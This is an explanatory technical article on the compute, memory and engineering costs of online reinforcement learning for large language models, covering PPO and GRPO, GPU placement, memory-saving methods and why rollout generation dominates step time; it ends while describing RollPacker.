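# The engineering burden and compute cost of distributed online reinforcement learning for large language models

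## What one step of online reinforcement learning involves

Online reinforcement learning trains a language model on text the model has just produced. Developers apply it after pretraining, which teaches the model to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers. In each step, the model generates several answers to a question. A program or a second model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The adjusted model then generates the answers for the next step.

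In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which aims to produce a helpful and harmless assistant, the scores come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict what people prefer. For reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the score often comes from a program that checks a final answer or runs unit tests. Both uses need many graphics processors (GPUs), often spread over many machines, and software that coordinates text generation and training. That burden may be one reason laboratories sometimes settle for simpler methods.

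### The parts of a step

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model's weights, written $\theta$, determine the probabilities. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta$. A rollout is one sample from the policy during training, which may be a single answer with its reasoning or a long series of tool calls and replies. The reward is the number assigned to a rollout.

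In its simplest form, one training step runs as follows.

1. The system draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The generator, meaning the inference software and its GPUs, produces several rollouts for each prompt, one token at a time.
3. A checking program or a reward model scores every rollout.
4. The system converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than expected.
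5. The trainer, meaning the software and GPUs that do the learning, computes a gradient from the advantages and updates the weights.
6. The trainer sends the new weights to the generator.

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of sixteen open-source training libraries, divides the same work into seven phases by separating the gradient computation from the weight update. In its description, each phase must finish before the next begins. The weight transfer is easy to overlook because the algorithm describes only one policy, but in practice the generator holds its own copy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such runs, lists the transfer as a "hidden stage".

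RLHF adds more models to the loop. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard system with four: the policy, the reward model, a critic that predicts the expected reward, and a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy used to limit drift. After the policy generates answers, the critic, reference model and reward model each process them in a single pass. Training then updates only the policy and the critic.

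### From rewards to weight changes

A unit test returns a pass or a fail, and no one can differentiate that result with respect to the model's weights. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem by differentiating the probability of the sampled text instead. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimator:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

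Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $c_t$ is the text before it, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch. The update raises the probability of a token if its advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. The advantage subtracts an expected reward because raw scores are noisy. If every reward were positive, an update using raw rewards would raise the probability of every sampled token, and only the size of the increase would distinguish good tokens from bad ones.

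The estimator holds for samples from the current policy. Schulman and colleagues warn that taking several optimisation steps on the same samples is "not well-justified" and often produces destructively large updates. Their remedy, proximal policy optimization (PPO), tracks how far the policy has moved by means of the importance ratio, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it:

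$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

PPO then maximises a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

When $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10 at generation, a positive advantage means that raising the probability increases the objective only up to 0.12, beyond which the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the gradient still lowers the probability of a token with negative advantage if that probability has risen to 0.15. Clipping does not guarantee that the probability stays between 0.08 and 0.12, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. *Optimization,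 Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore describes clipping as a limit on the incentive to change the probability, not a hard boundary.

On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Those policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the right setting for language models is less clear. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28, because under the lower value a useful but rare token with probability 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanished. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used $\epsilon = 10$ in one stage. Because a ratio cannot be negative, the lower bound never applies at that value,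 and the upper bound applies only after an elevenfold increase.

### Advantages from a group of rollouts

PPO normally takes its expected reward from the critic. For language models this is awkward, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains: the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a value for every token although usually only the last token receives a score. DeepSeekMath introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares rollouts of the same prompt with one another. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

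$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the score judges only the outcome, every token in the rollout receives this same value. For each prompt, GRPO then maximises an objective much like PPO's:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\left(m_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $n_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, and $m_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped minimum for token $t$ of that rollout, with the group advantage $\hat{A}_i$ replacing the critic's estimate. The last term penalises divergence $D_{i,t}$ from the reference model, with strength $\beta$. DAPO omits this penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

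Suppose the policy attempts one maths problem eight times and the checker returns 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the two correct rollouts more probable and those of the other six less so. Other counts give other weights:

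| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by eight. Some software divides by seven, which would change 1.73 to 1.62, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by the standard deviation is itself disputed because it gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts agree, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in its account of GRPO. Omitting this step removes the bias but also shrinks the signal from a hard problem that the policy has solved only once or twice, which may be the signal a developer most wants.

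If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so all eight advantages are 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The rewards also contribute nothing if all eight rollouts fail, although in both cases the generator has done the full work of producing them.

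Groups with equal rewards are common when problems are very easy or very hard for the policy. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all eight rewards agree with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is under 1 percent for $p = 0.5$, but 43 percent for $p = 0.9$ and 92 percent for $p = 0.99$. More rollouts are therefore wasted as the model masters its training problems, and the DAPO team saw the share of fully solved prompts rise throughout training. They discarded groups with equal rewards and kept sampling new prompts until the batch was full. Adding this to their other changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 percent, the largest single gain they listed. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, adopts a similar filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering steers training towards problems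 of middling difficulty, since the hardest ones are usually filtered out, and proposes sampling more rollouts for hard prompts instead.

### Why the data cannot exist beforehand

Supervised fine-tuning and offline preference training also raise the probability of some texts, and preference training lowers the probability of others. DeepSeekMath writes the gradients of all these methods in one form, as a sum of terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, each multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the texts are fixed examples and every coefficient is 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known offline method, trains on pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand. GRPO and PPO train on texts that the policy generates during the run.

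Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model went through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in turn. For fine-tuning, the developers assembled about 2.25 million prompts with answers, and many of the answers came from other models such as QwQ-32B. For preference training, they built a pool of 200,000 answer pairs, with the better answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the worse from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. They could train on both datasets repeatedly, trying different learning rates, without generating new answers. The reinforcement learning stage began with roughly 100,000 prompts, but the policy had to generate the training answers during the run.

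Those answers lose value quickly. Each update changes the model's probabilities, so older rollouts are samples from an earlier policy. The importance ratio can reweight them, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes its role as approximating an update on samples from the current policy. The approximation gets worse as the two policies diverge. Reweighting a whole rollout exactly would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and over 32,000 tokens, a rise of just 0.1 percent in each token's probability produces a factor of almost 80 trillion. Using a separate ratio for each token avoids such large factors but ignores how the rest of the text has become more or less likely. Reweighting also cannot supply answers that the old policy never produced, including new mistakes that the current policy has begun to make.

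DeepSeekMath tested the effect on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One version learned from correct answers sampled once from the starting model, and the other from correct answers newly sampled from the current policy during training. They performed about equally at first, but the version with fresh samples later scored clearly higher on both benchmarks. This is consistent with old samples becoming misleading only as the policy moves away from them, though results from one small model on two benchmarks cannot establish how large the advantage is elsewhere.

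Each batch of rollouts is normally reused a little, for several updates. DAPO and DeepSeek-R1 both generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 portions and made one update on each, so by the last portion the policy was 15 updates ahead of the version that had generated the data. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 updates this way, which still required about 650 rounds of generation.

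### What a run costs in time

When the phases run one after another, the duration of a run is a sum. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write it in essentially this form:

$$T_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(T_{\text{generate}}^{(t)} + T_{\text{score}}^{(t)} + T_{\text{update}}^{(t)} + T_{\text{sync}}^{(t)}\right)$$

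Each step includes the time to generate rollouts, score them, update the weights and send the weights to the generator. Generation usually takes the longest. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that it dominated both time and energy use in the Olmo 3 runs.

The number of steps, $N$, also depends on the method. DAPO reached 50 percent on AIME 2024 with half the updates that DeepSeek had needed to bring the same base model to 47 percent. It used more than half the compute, however, because it also generates the groups it throws away. A change that reduces the compute per step can likewise lose its benefit if the policy then needs more steps to reach the same quality. Few studies check both effects. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 had reported gains in both the cost of producing rollouts and the amount of rollout work needed. Sometimes the budget sets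 $N$. The Olmo team extended its 32-billion-parameter run from 750 steps to 2,300 and stopped for lack of compute while performance was still improving.

The running example for the costs of a step comes from Hugging Face. The policy is a dense model with 32 billion parameters, all of which are used for every token. Each step generates 8 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, or 512 rollouts. At 32,000 tokens per rollout, a step produces about 16.4 million tokens. This scale is realistic, since each update of DeepSeek-R1-Zero also used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 prompts, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for most of the run. The difference in how the rollouts are divided among prompts may matter little, since *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found similar learning curves for GRPO configurations with the same total number of rollouts, within the range it measured.

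The example assumes that every rollout has the full length. Real rollouts vary widely in length, and Hugging Face gives a range of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens for a single prompt. The example therefore overstates the number of tokens in a typical step and leaves out the time finished rollouts spend waiting for the longest one.

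## How many models a run must hold in memory

The policy in the running example has 32 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, its weights take 64 GB and fit on one 80 GB GPU. Training it with PPO takes at least fifteen of these GPUs, because the trainer stores much more than the weights and because PPO needs three other models.

### Trained and frozen models

Sheng and colleagues explain that the reference and reward models need memory only for their parameters because they stay frozen. PPO trains the policy and the critic, so these also need memory for gradients and optimiser state.

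The optimiser is usually Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. In mixed-precision training, the GPUs compute with 16-bit weights but Adam applies its changes to a 32-bit copy. The copy is there because the changes are tiny. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 0.01 lie about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to such a weight would leave it unchanged. The bytes per parameter are then

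$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{16-bit weight}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{gradient}}+\underbrace{4}_{\text{32-bit weight}}+\underbrace{4+4}_{\text{Adam's averages}}=16$$

Yang, Li and Wen (2026) use the same figure in *CTRL*. So does *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), which limited its training experiments to models below 0.5 billion parameters because its GPU had only 22 GB. Some systems need more memory. For example, Sheng and colleagues keep gradients in 32 bits, which adds 2 bytes per parameter, or 64 GB for each trained model in the running example.

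If all four models have 32 billion parameters, the totals in GB are:

| | PPO with a reward model | GRPO with a programmed reward | The same without a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| Critic (trained) | 512 | – | – |
| Reference model (frozen) | 64 | 64 | – |
| Reward model (frozen) | 64 | – | – |
| Total | 1,152 | 576 | 512 |

The last column applies to runs that omit the penalty for diverging from the reference model, such as the GRPO experiment in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

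The four models can differ in size. Sheng and colleagues also tested a policy with 13 billion parameters alongside a critic and a reward model with 70 billion each, because developers expect a larger critic and reward model to give better alignment. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, the critic would take up 1,120 GB of the 1,494 GB total.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient RLHF* that PPO needs more than three times as much memory as supervised fine-tuning. The table gives a ratio of only 2.25, but it leaves out all memory use that grows with the length of the text.

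### Memory that grows with the text

Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the trainer needs again to compute gradients. The trainer can process a few rollouts at a time and add up their gradients, so it never has to hold the activations of all 512 at once. But even one long rollout takes a lot of memory. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) measured a 27-billion-parameter architecture on a single GPU, training only a small add-on to frozen weights. Peak memory rose from 70 GB at 8,192 tokens to 82 GB at 16,384. At that rate, a rollout of 32,000 tokens would need about 45 GB on top of the weights. The test already used recomputation, which saves memory but slows training because the trainer discards most activations and calculates them again during the backward pass.

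The output layer can cause another peak in memory use because it computes a number for every vocabulary entry at every position. The Qwen3 models have 152,000 entries, so at 4 bytes per number, a 32,000-token rollout would produce 19.5 GB of output. Yang and colleagues avoid this by running the layer on one chunk of tokens at a time. In *MetroRLHF*, Cui and Cheng (2025) also identify the policy update as the phase when memory use becomes prohibitive, especially for long outputs.

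The generator needs no gradients or optimiser state. It does need its own 64 GB copy of the weights and a KV cache, which stores the keys and values that the attention layers have computed for earlier tokens. The cache takes up this many bytes per token:

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The language model in Qwen3-VL 32B has 64 layers and 64 query heads, according to *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026). Every eight query heads share one key-value head, so there are eight key-value heads. Assuming a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token needs 262,144 bytes of key-value cache and a full-length rollout needs 8.4 GB. Holding all 512 rollouts at once would take 4.3 TB, nearly four times as much as the four PPO models together.

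Generators with less memory process the rollouts in smaller batches. If the example's policy has this architecture, its weights leave 16 GB free on one 80 GB GPU, enough for one full-length rollout. Two GPUs that split one copy of the weights have 96 GB free in total, enough for eleven.

### Two layouts for the same weights

Several GPUs can work on one model in two basic ways. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every layer, and the GPUs exchange partial results as they compute each layer. Data parallelism gives each GPU, or each group of GPUs, a complete copy of the model and a different share of the texts.

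Training works well with many slices because it has 16 bytes per parameter to spread out and processes thousands of tokens in one pass, which gives every GPU plenty to compute between exchanges. Generation tends to work better with fewer slices and more copies, because each pass adds only one token per rollout and the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights and cache from memory. Sheng and colleagues tested this on 16 GPUs, using a policy cut into eight slices for training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, generating with two slices took 60.3 percent less time than with eight. For a 13-billion-parameter model, four slices were best and took 36.4 percent less time. Using even fewer slices gave no further speedup, because each GPU then had to hold a larger KV cache.

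Using both layouts means rearranging the weights in every step, which engineers call resharding. Suppose GPUs 1, 2, 3 and 4 hold quarters A, B, C and D of the weights, respectively, for training, and generation needs two copies, each divided into halves AB and CD. The conventional assignment gives AB to GPUs 1 and 3 and CD to GPUs 2 and 4. GPU 2 holds B from training but needs C and D to generate, so it must store all three. HybridFlow, a system built by Sheng and colleagues, gives AB to GPUs 1 and 2 and CD to GPUs 3 and 4, so every GPU reuses its training quarter and fetches only one more.

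For the 64 GB of weights in the running example, the formulas in the HybridFlow paper give 16 GB of incoming data per GPU, compared with 48 GB for the conventional method. The conventional method also collects the whole model on every GPU first, so its peak memory for the weights is 64 GB per GPU, compared with 32 GB for HybridFlow. In the paper's measurements, HybridFlow shortened the switch from training to generation by 55.2 percent on average compared with earlier systems. The largest saving was 78.2 seconds, with a 70-billion-parameter model.

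### Sharing GPUs or separating them

Resharding in place requires colocated placement, in which the generator and trainer take turns on the same GPUs. Colocation needs fewer GPUs and transfers weights with almost no overhead, as Hugging Face notes, but one side always waits for the other. Disaggregated placement gives each side its own GPUs so that both can work at once, but it requires more hardware and a transfer of weights between the two pools.

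Colocation also makes memory tight. Eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB in total. GRPO without a reference model uses 512 GB for training and 64 GB for one generator copy, which leaves room for the KV cache of seven full-length rollouts. Moving the training state to host (CPU) memory would make room for 68. The generator can also release its cache while the trainer runs.

These switches take up a smaller share of each step's time as rollouts get longer. Yang and colleagues measured this in verl, an open-source training library, on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Switching took 21 percent of a step's time when answers averaged 70 tokens and about 1 percent when they averaged more than 8,000.

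HybridFlow is the origin of verl. When Sheng and colleagues presented it in 2024, each of the systems they compared it with supported a single placement:

- DeepSpeed-Chat put all the models on the same GPUs and resharded the policy between training and generation.
- OpenRLHF gave each model separate GPUs and kept two copies of the policy, one for training and one for generation.
- NeMo-Aligner put the policy and reference model on one set of GPUs and the critic and reward model on another, with the same layout for training and generation.

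HybridFlow searches for a way to place the models on the GPUs. There are 15 ways to group four models, and for each one the software estimates how long a training step would take under different divisions of the GPUs. The search took at most half an hour. A central program coordinates the models, while each model runs its own distributed program, so a developer can change the placement without rewriting the algorithm.

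HybridFlow reports 1.53 to 20.57 times the throughput of other systems, in tests on up to 128 A100 GPUs with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest gain was over OpenRLHF, using a method without a critic on a 7-billion-parameter model and 128 GPUs. The largest was over NeMo-Aligner on PPO, but it is poor evidence for the value of flexible placement because NeMo-Aligner's generator had no KV cache and therefore spent up to 81.2 percent of each step generating. The average PPO gains of 3.67 times over DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times over OpenRLHF are more informative, although every answer in those runs had exactly 1,024 tokens, which is much shorter and more uniform than the output of a reasoning model.

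The fastest placement depended on the size of the cluster and the models. With four models of equal size, colocating all of them was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs. On 128 GPUs, models with 34 billion parameters ran fastest when split into two groups on separate GPUs, and models with 13 billion ran fastest when each had its own GPUs. Because the batch size was fixed, spreading every model across a large cluster left each GPU with too little work.

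verl has since become a standard tool. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) counted 23,926 GitHub stars for the library in October 2026, the most of any open reinforcement learning framework on its list.

### Reducing the memory

Dropping the critic saves 512 GB of the 1,152 GB in the running example. The saving holds at large scale, since DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO instead compares several rollouts of each prompt, which Hugging Face lists among the reasons generation has become such a bottleneck. The amount of extra compute depends on the PPO run used for comparison, since PPO could use the same number of rollouts on more prompts.

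Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of policy parameters that need training. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 163,840 parameters, about 0.6 percent of the matrix's 26.2 million. At that share, the example's training state would take about 3 GB on top of 64 GB of frozen weights, compared with 512 GB for full training. Switching the adapter off recovers the starting model, so the same weights can also serve as the reference model.

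Santacroce and colleagues found in 2023 that PPO with LoRA used less memory than supervised fine-tuning. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applied adapters to the reward model as well as the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning Under Memory Constraints* (2025), Lee and Tong combined LoRA with critic-free methods on a single 40 GB GPU, which they describe as a common limit in academic settings.

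LoRA still needs the frozen weights in memory, and a colocated run often holds two copies, one for the generator and one for the trainer. For a model with 27 billion parameters, two 16-bit copies take 108 GB, too much for an 80 GB GPU. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) had the trainer read the generator's 8-bit weights directly, which let them train a model of this size on one 48 GB GPU. *QeRL* (2025) used 4-bit weights, which reduced models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to 25–30% of their 16-bit size. Training ran at 0.7 to 0.8 times the speed of ordinary LoRA with the older NF4 format, and at 1.2 to 1.5 times with NVFP4.

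Tran and Yu cite work from Thinking Machines Lab for the claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Software support has been slower to arrive, and Hugging Face found it sparse among the sixteen libraries it surveyed in March 2026. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes an asynchronous trainer, added to Hugging Face's own library TRL in September, that sends only the adapter to the generator.

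Offloading keeps all the weights trainable and stores part of the training state in host memory. With CTRL, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four gaming cards with 24 GiB each. Without offloading, the training state would have taken 30.5 GiB per card. CTRL keeps that state on the host, runs Adam on the CPU and passes the weights through the GPU a few layers at a time, so the trainer and generator together peak at 23.5 GiB. Running verl's offloaded trainer beside a permanent generator failed on these cards because either the KV cache was too small for one maximum-length request or the memory overflowed. Yang and colleagues tested CTRL on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using four to eight GPUs. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2026) combined offloading with 8-bit training to fit a 32-billion-parameter model on four similar cards, but its system is for ordinary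 language-model training and needs no room for a generator.

The most drastic reduction comes from Du (2026), in *PocketRL*, published in November 2026, which does without offloading. It relies on the structure of the gradient. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient is a sum over tokens:

$$G = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient with respect to its output. Every row of $G$ is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs. If a few directions, the columns of a matrix $Q$, capture most of the variation in the inputs, then $GQ$ retains most of the gradient, and Adam needs averages only for $GQ$. With 4,096 input dimensions and 128 directions, the gradient and both averages would shrink to one thirty-second of their size. PocketRL fits the directions to the inputs by QR factorisation, a standard way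 to construct perpendicular directions. Du reports that these directions retain far more of the gradient than the random ones used in earlier work.

PocketRL also replaces the 32-bit copy of the weights with an extra half byte per 16-bit weight, which stores the rounding error so that small changes can accumulate until they are large enough to alter the weight. This takes 2.5 bytes per parameter instead of 6, and the generator uses the same 16-bit weights. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters then take up 17.5 GB of a 32 GB card.

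Together, the two techniques reduced the memory for training such a model by 84 percent. Du trained it on one RTX 5090, a consumer card, in less than eight hours for $4.71, and reports that this was under 9 percent of the cost of comparable models. PocketRL also runs a 27-billion-parameter model on four RTX 5090s, where Du reports that each training step cost over 77 percent less than with similar software. *Can A Gamer Train A Mathematical Reasoning Model?* (2025) had already reported training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a 16 GB gaming card.

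These figures are the developer's own and come from systems far smaller than the clusters laboratories use to train their largest models. The savings are also in memory per parameter, while the KV cache grows with every token. On four such cards, the running example's weights would take up 80 GB of 128 GB. Even if the KV cache could use all of the remaining 48 GB, the generator could hold only five of the 512 full-length rollouts at a time.

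## Why generating the samples takes most of the time

In the running example, generating the rollouts for one step takes about 3.8 GPU-hours and computing the update takes about 2.2, although the update needs three times as much arithmetic. Generation is slower because the model writes a text one token at a time, while the trainer can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

### Decoding one token at a time

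A model needs the previous token before it can generate the next one, so a rollout of 32,000 tokens takes 32,000 passes through the network, one after another. Engineers call this decoding. In every pass, the GPU reads all the weights from its memory, along with the KV cache for the text so far. It uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token.

This calculation assumes an H100 GPU that can read 3.35 TB per second from its memory and perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Generating one token in the running example requires reading 64 GB of weights, which takes 19 milliseconds, and performing 64 billion operations, which would take 0.065 milliseconds. A GPU that decodes a single rollout therefore produces about 52 tokens per second and leaves its arithmetic units idle more than 99 percent of the time. In training, the whole text already exists, so each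 weight the GPU reads is used for thousands of tokens and arithmetic becomes the main limit.

Batching recovers part of the loss. If a GPU decodes 32 rollouts together, it reads the weights once to produce a new token for each, and the pass takes only a little longer than it would for one rollout. If the GPU had to read only the weights, it could handle about 300 rollouts before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. The KV cache sets a much lower limit. Each rollout has its own cache, except for the part that covers a shared prompt, and the GPU must store all the caches and read them in each pass. When caches fill the 16 GB that the example's weights leave free on an 80 GB GPU, a pass takes 24 milliseconds, so the GPU completes about 42 passes per second. To produce 1,200 tokens per second, it must decode about 29 rollouts at once, which leaves room for only about 2,100 tokens in each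 rollout's cache.

### Generation and update compared

The figure of 1,200 tokens per second comes from a benchmark that Hugging Face cites for a 32-billion-parameter model running on one H100 with the vLLM inference engine. It is the total for all the rollouts that the GPU decodes at once. At that speed, the example's 16.4 million tokens take 3.8 GPU-hours, or about 28 minutes on eight GPUs if throughput grows in proportion. In the same benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 6,300 tokens per second, more than five times as many, because a smaller model has fewer weights to read and leaves more memory for the cache.

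For the update, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If the trainer reaches 40 percent of the GPU's peak speed, which is an assumption, the update takes

$$\frac{6 \times 32\times10^{9} \times 16.4\times10^{6}}{0.4 \times 989\times10^{12}} \approx 8{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 2.2\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

Generation needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, a third of the arithmetic of training. Over 13,650 seconds, that averages 77 trillion operations per second, or about 8 percent of peak.

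Both estimates leave out attention, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a full-length rollout, each token has an average of 16,000 tokens before it. With 64 layers, each with 64 query heads of dimension 128, attending to them takes about 34 billion operations per token, about half the 64 billion for the weights. Including attention would raise the update to about 3.4 GPU-hours. The generation estimate is also too low for full-length rollouts, because the benchmark speed implies much shorter caches. The cache of a full-length rollout averages 4.2 GB, which an H100 can read only 800 times per second, so generation would take at least 5.7 GPU-hours. Each correction adds about half to its original estimate, so generation still accounts for about 63 percent of the combined time.

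### Measured shares of a training step

Gholipour and colleagues timed synchronous training on workloads derived from production traffic. Over the first 60 steps, generation took 49 percent of the average step, and 58 percent in a variant with longer chains of reasoning. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues) reports shares of around 70 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800 GPUs. *History Doesn't Repeat Itself but Rollouts Rhyme* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest shares, measured while training 32-billion-parameter models.

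| Measured by | Workload | Maximum length | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production traffic | – | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production traffic, longer reasoning | – | 58% |
| Gao and colleagues | Code | 16,000 | 66% |
| Gao and colleagues | Answers scored by a language model | 16,000 | 71% |
| Gao and colleagues | Mathematics | 16,000 | 72% |
| He and colleagues | Code | 16,000 | 84% |
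| He and colleagues | Mathematics | 16,000 | 91% |
| He and colleagues | Longer responses | 32,000 or more | over 95% |

Much of the difference probably comes from response length. Gao and He used the same maximum, but three quarters of the responses in Gao's runs had no more than about 1,100 tokens, while the average in a step that He and colleagues examined was 5,300. Model size and hardware also differed. Gholipour and colleagues attribute their lower figures to the short, production-style responses in their data. They also measured only the start of training, and responses often get longer later. In one of He's runs, the average grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps.

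Some of the cited figures are second-hand. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives generation's share of running time as over 90 percent, but that figure comes from an earlier paper on OpenRLHF.

Speeding up generation helps more when generation takes a larger share of each step. If it takes 91 percent of a step, doubling its speed makes the whole step 1.8 times as fast. If it takes 49 percent, doubling its speed makes the step 1.3 times as fast, and even instantaneous generation would not quite double the step's speed.

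### Waiting for the longest rollout

A few unusually long rollouts, known as stragglers, can delay the whole batch, because synchronous training cannot begin the update until every rollout is complete.

Suppose eight GPUs each decode one rollout at 50 tokens per second. The rollouts have 1,000, 1,000, 1,500, 1,500, 2,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Seven finish within a minute, but the last takes 320 seconds. The eight GPUs are occupied for 2,560 GPU-seconds but generate tokens for only 560, so they are idle 78 percent of the time. Without the longest rollout, the update could begin after 60 seconds.

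GPUs decode many rollouts at once and can start a new one whenever another finishes, so they stay busy while requests remain in the queue. Once the queue is empty, GPUs that finish early sit idle while others decode the longest responses. In Gao's measurements, the longest response was 25 to 32 times as long as the median. GPU utilisation peaked near 80 percent early in the generation phase and fell to zero on each GPU that ran out of work. Of the 64 GPUs that He and colleagues monitored, the first to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the phase.

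Adding more copies of the model does not make the last rollout finish sooner, because its tokens still have to be generated one after another. In the running example, a single full-length rollout takes about 11 minutes on one H100, even if the GPU is running nothing else. Splitting the model over more GPUs shortens each pass, but Sheng and colleagues found that it makes generation less efficient for the batch as a whole.

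A chatbot service has a similar problem with long answers, but it must handle requests as they arrive. Gholipour and colleagues point out that a training system, by contrast, knows all the prompts in a batch beforehand, can reorder them, and often processes the same prompts again in later passes through the dataset. Most of the following remedies rely on one of these facts.

### Postponing or interrupting long rollouts

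The simplest way to shorten the wait is to lower the maximum length, but the policy then gets no reward for solutions that need more tokens. The DeepScaleR project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, raising the limit in stages from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8 to 43.1 percent. Gholipour and colleagues note that the training objective changes between such stages.

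RollPacker (Gao et al.) keeps the full response length but collects the slow prompts into separate steps. In a short round, it starts more prompts than it needs, and more rollouts of each, then keeps whichever finish first. It aborts the rest and queues the unfinished prompts. Once the queue holds a full batch, the system runs a long round, in which every rollout can continue to the maximum length.

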